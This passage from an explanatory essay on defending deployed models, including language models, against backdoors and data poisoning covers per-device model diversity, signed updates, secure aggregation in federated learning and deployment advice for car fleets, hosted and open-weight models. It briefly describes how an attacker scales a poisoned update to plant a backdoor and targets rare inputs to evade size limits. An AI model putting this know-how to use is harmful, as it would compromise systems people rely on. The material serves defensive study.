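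The figure of 5,000 is also a net change. The defence might cause 25,000 new errors and correct 20,000 old ones, and most of the new errors might involve stop signs. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues that overall clean accuracy doesn't show whether a repaired model can still do what it could do before. The manufacturer should therefore count errors separately for each kind of sign and weight them by the harm they could cause.

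### How the defences interfere with one another

Copies with different weights no longer share a hash. The manufacturer could build and sign 100,000 complete files, totalling 5 terabytes if each is 50 megabytes. It could instead sign the base model once, together with the secret number and the program that uses it to turn the base model into each car's version. This requires the program to give exactly the same result on every machine, which small differences in rounding can prevent.

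The QIM attractors avoid most of this work because they don't change the base weights and add only about 2 kilobytes per car. The manufacturer could keep one signed base file and sign a total of 200 megabytes of additions for the whole fleet. PARDEF's secret reordering can use a different key for each device. The protected part of the device can restore the original order and apply a new key without retraining, and it can use version tags to refuse an outdated key. However, reordering of any kind leaves all the cars with the same weaknesses.

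Acceptance tests become harder too, since nobody can thoroughly test 100,000 versions, one per car. Testing 300 at random without finding a fault gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the versions have it, so up to 1,000 cars could still have the fault.

Protecting participants' privacy can also make poisoned updates harder to filter out. In secure aggregation, participants hide their updates from the server with random numbers that cancel in the total. If one car's update is 0.2 and another's is 0.3, they can agree on the number 7, which the first adds and the second subtracts. They send 7.2 and −6.7, which add up to 0.5. The server learns the sum but can't inspect either update, so it can't run Krum or FLAME in the usual way. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, explain that filtering hidden updates would require general-purpose cryptographic computation with prohibitive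 overhead.

RoFL can still enforce a size limit when updates are hidden from the server. Each participant attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it. In tests without the limit, an attacker who controlled one participant in a single round could plant a backdoor by multiplying that participant's update by 30 or 100. The limit stopped this attack, but it was much less effective when the attacker targeted rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, because few honest participants had examples that would correct the error.

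Frequent updates shorten the time a fleet runs with a known fault, but they leave less time to test for new ones. Each release is also another opportunity for poisoned data to get in. A manufacturer could keep a fast route for rollbacks and urgent corrections, and send all other updates through a slower one.

### Three deployments

For a vehicle fleet, signed updates, a hash check at every start and a clean spare copy do not reduce accuracy and should come first. The two-server design of Uptane and a separate key for each release stage add protection against an intruder in one part of the release system. Poisoned photographs and altered signs need other defences. The manufacturer can test for poisoned photographs and stage the release, and different weights would help with altered signs if the break-even calculation favours them. The attractors also require protected hardware in the car.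 The chosen defences have to keep working when a car has no connection.

A centrally hosted language model has fewer places to defend, but one edit to a stored file can reach every user. The provider can check the file whenever a server loads it and can withdraw a bad version within a day or so. It can also run defences such as CleanGen, which use a second model alongside the first and might need more hardware than a car has. If the provider trains on users' ratings, it needs to limit how much any one account can contribute.

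Diversity is harder for such a provider to achieve. Zhang and colleagues discuss a proposal to serve users from a small pool of *m* different models, so that the attacker and the victim get the same one with probability 1/*m*. With six models, that probability is still about 17%. Users see only the answers, so they can't check any of this themselves and depend on the provider or on outside auditors with access to the weights. If the model acts as an agent, its users can still restrict its permissions and require approval for dangerous commands.

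When model weights are openly available for download, users can inspect them in full, but the publisher cannot recall copies already downloaded. A signature helps only if the publisher is honest and the user downloads the signed version. An attacker can download and study the same file, so defences that rely on secret differences between copies are unavailable unless users create those differences themselves.

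Most of the work therefore falls to the person who downloads the model. They can pin the hash, test the exact version they intend to run, try it on a few isolated machines first, and record its source in case of a recall. If they find a backdoor, they should replace the model because, as Reese and colleagues conclude, nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain the model is clean.
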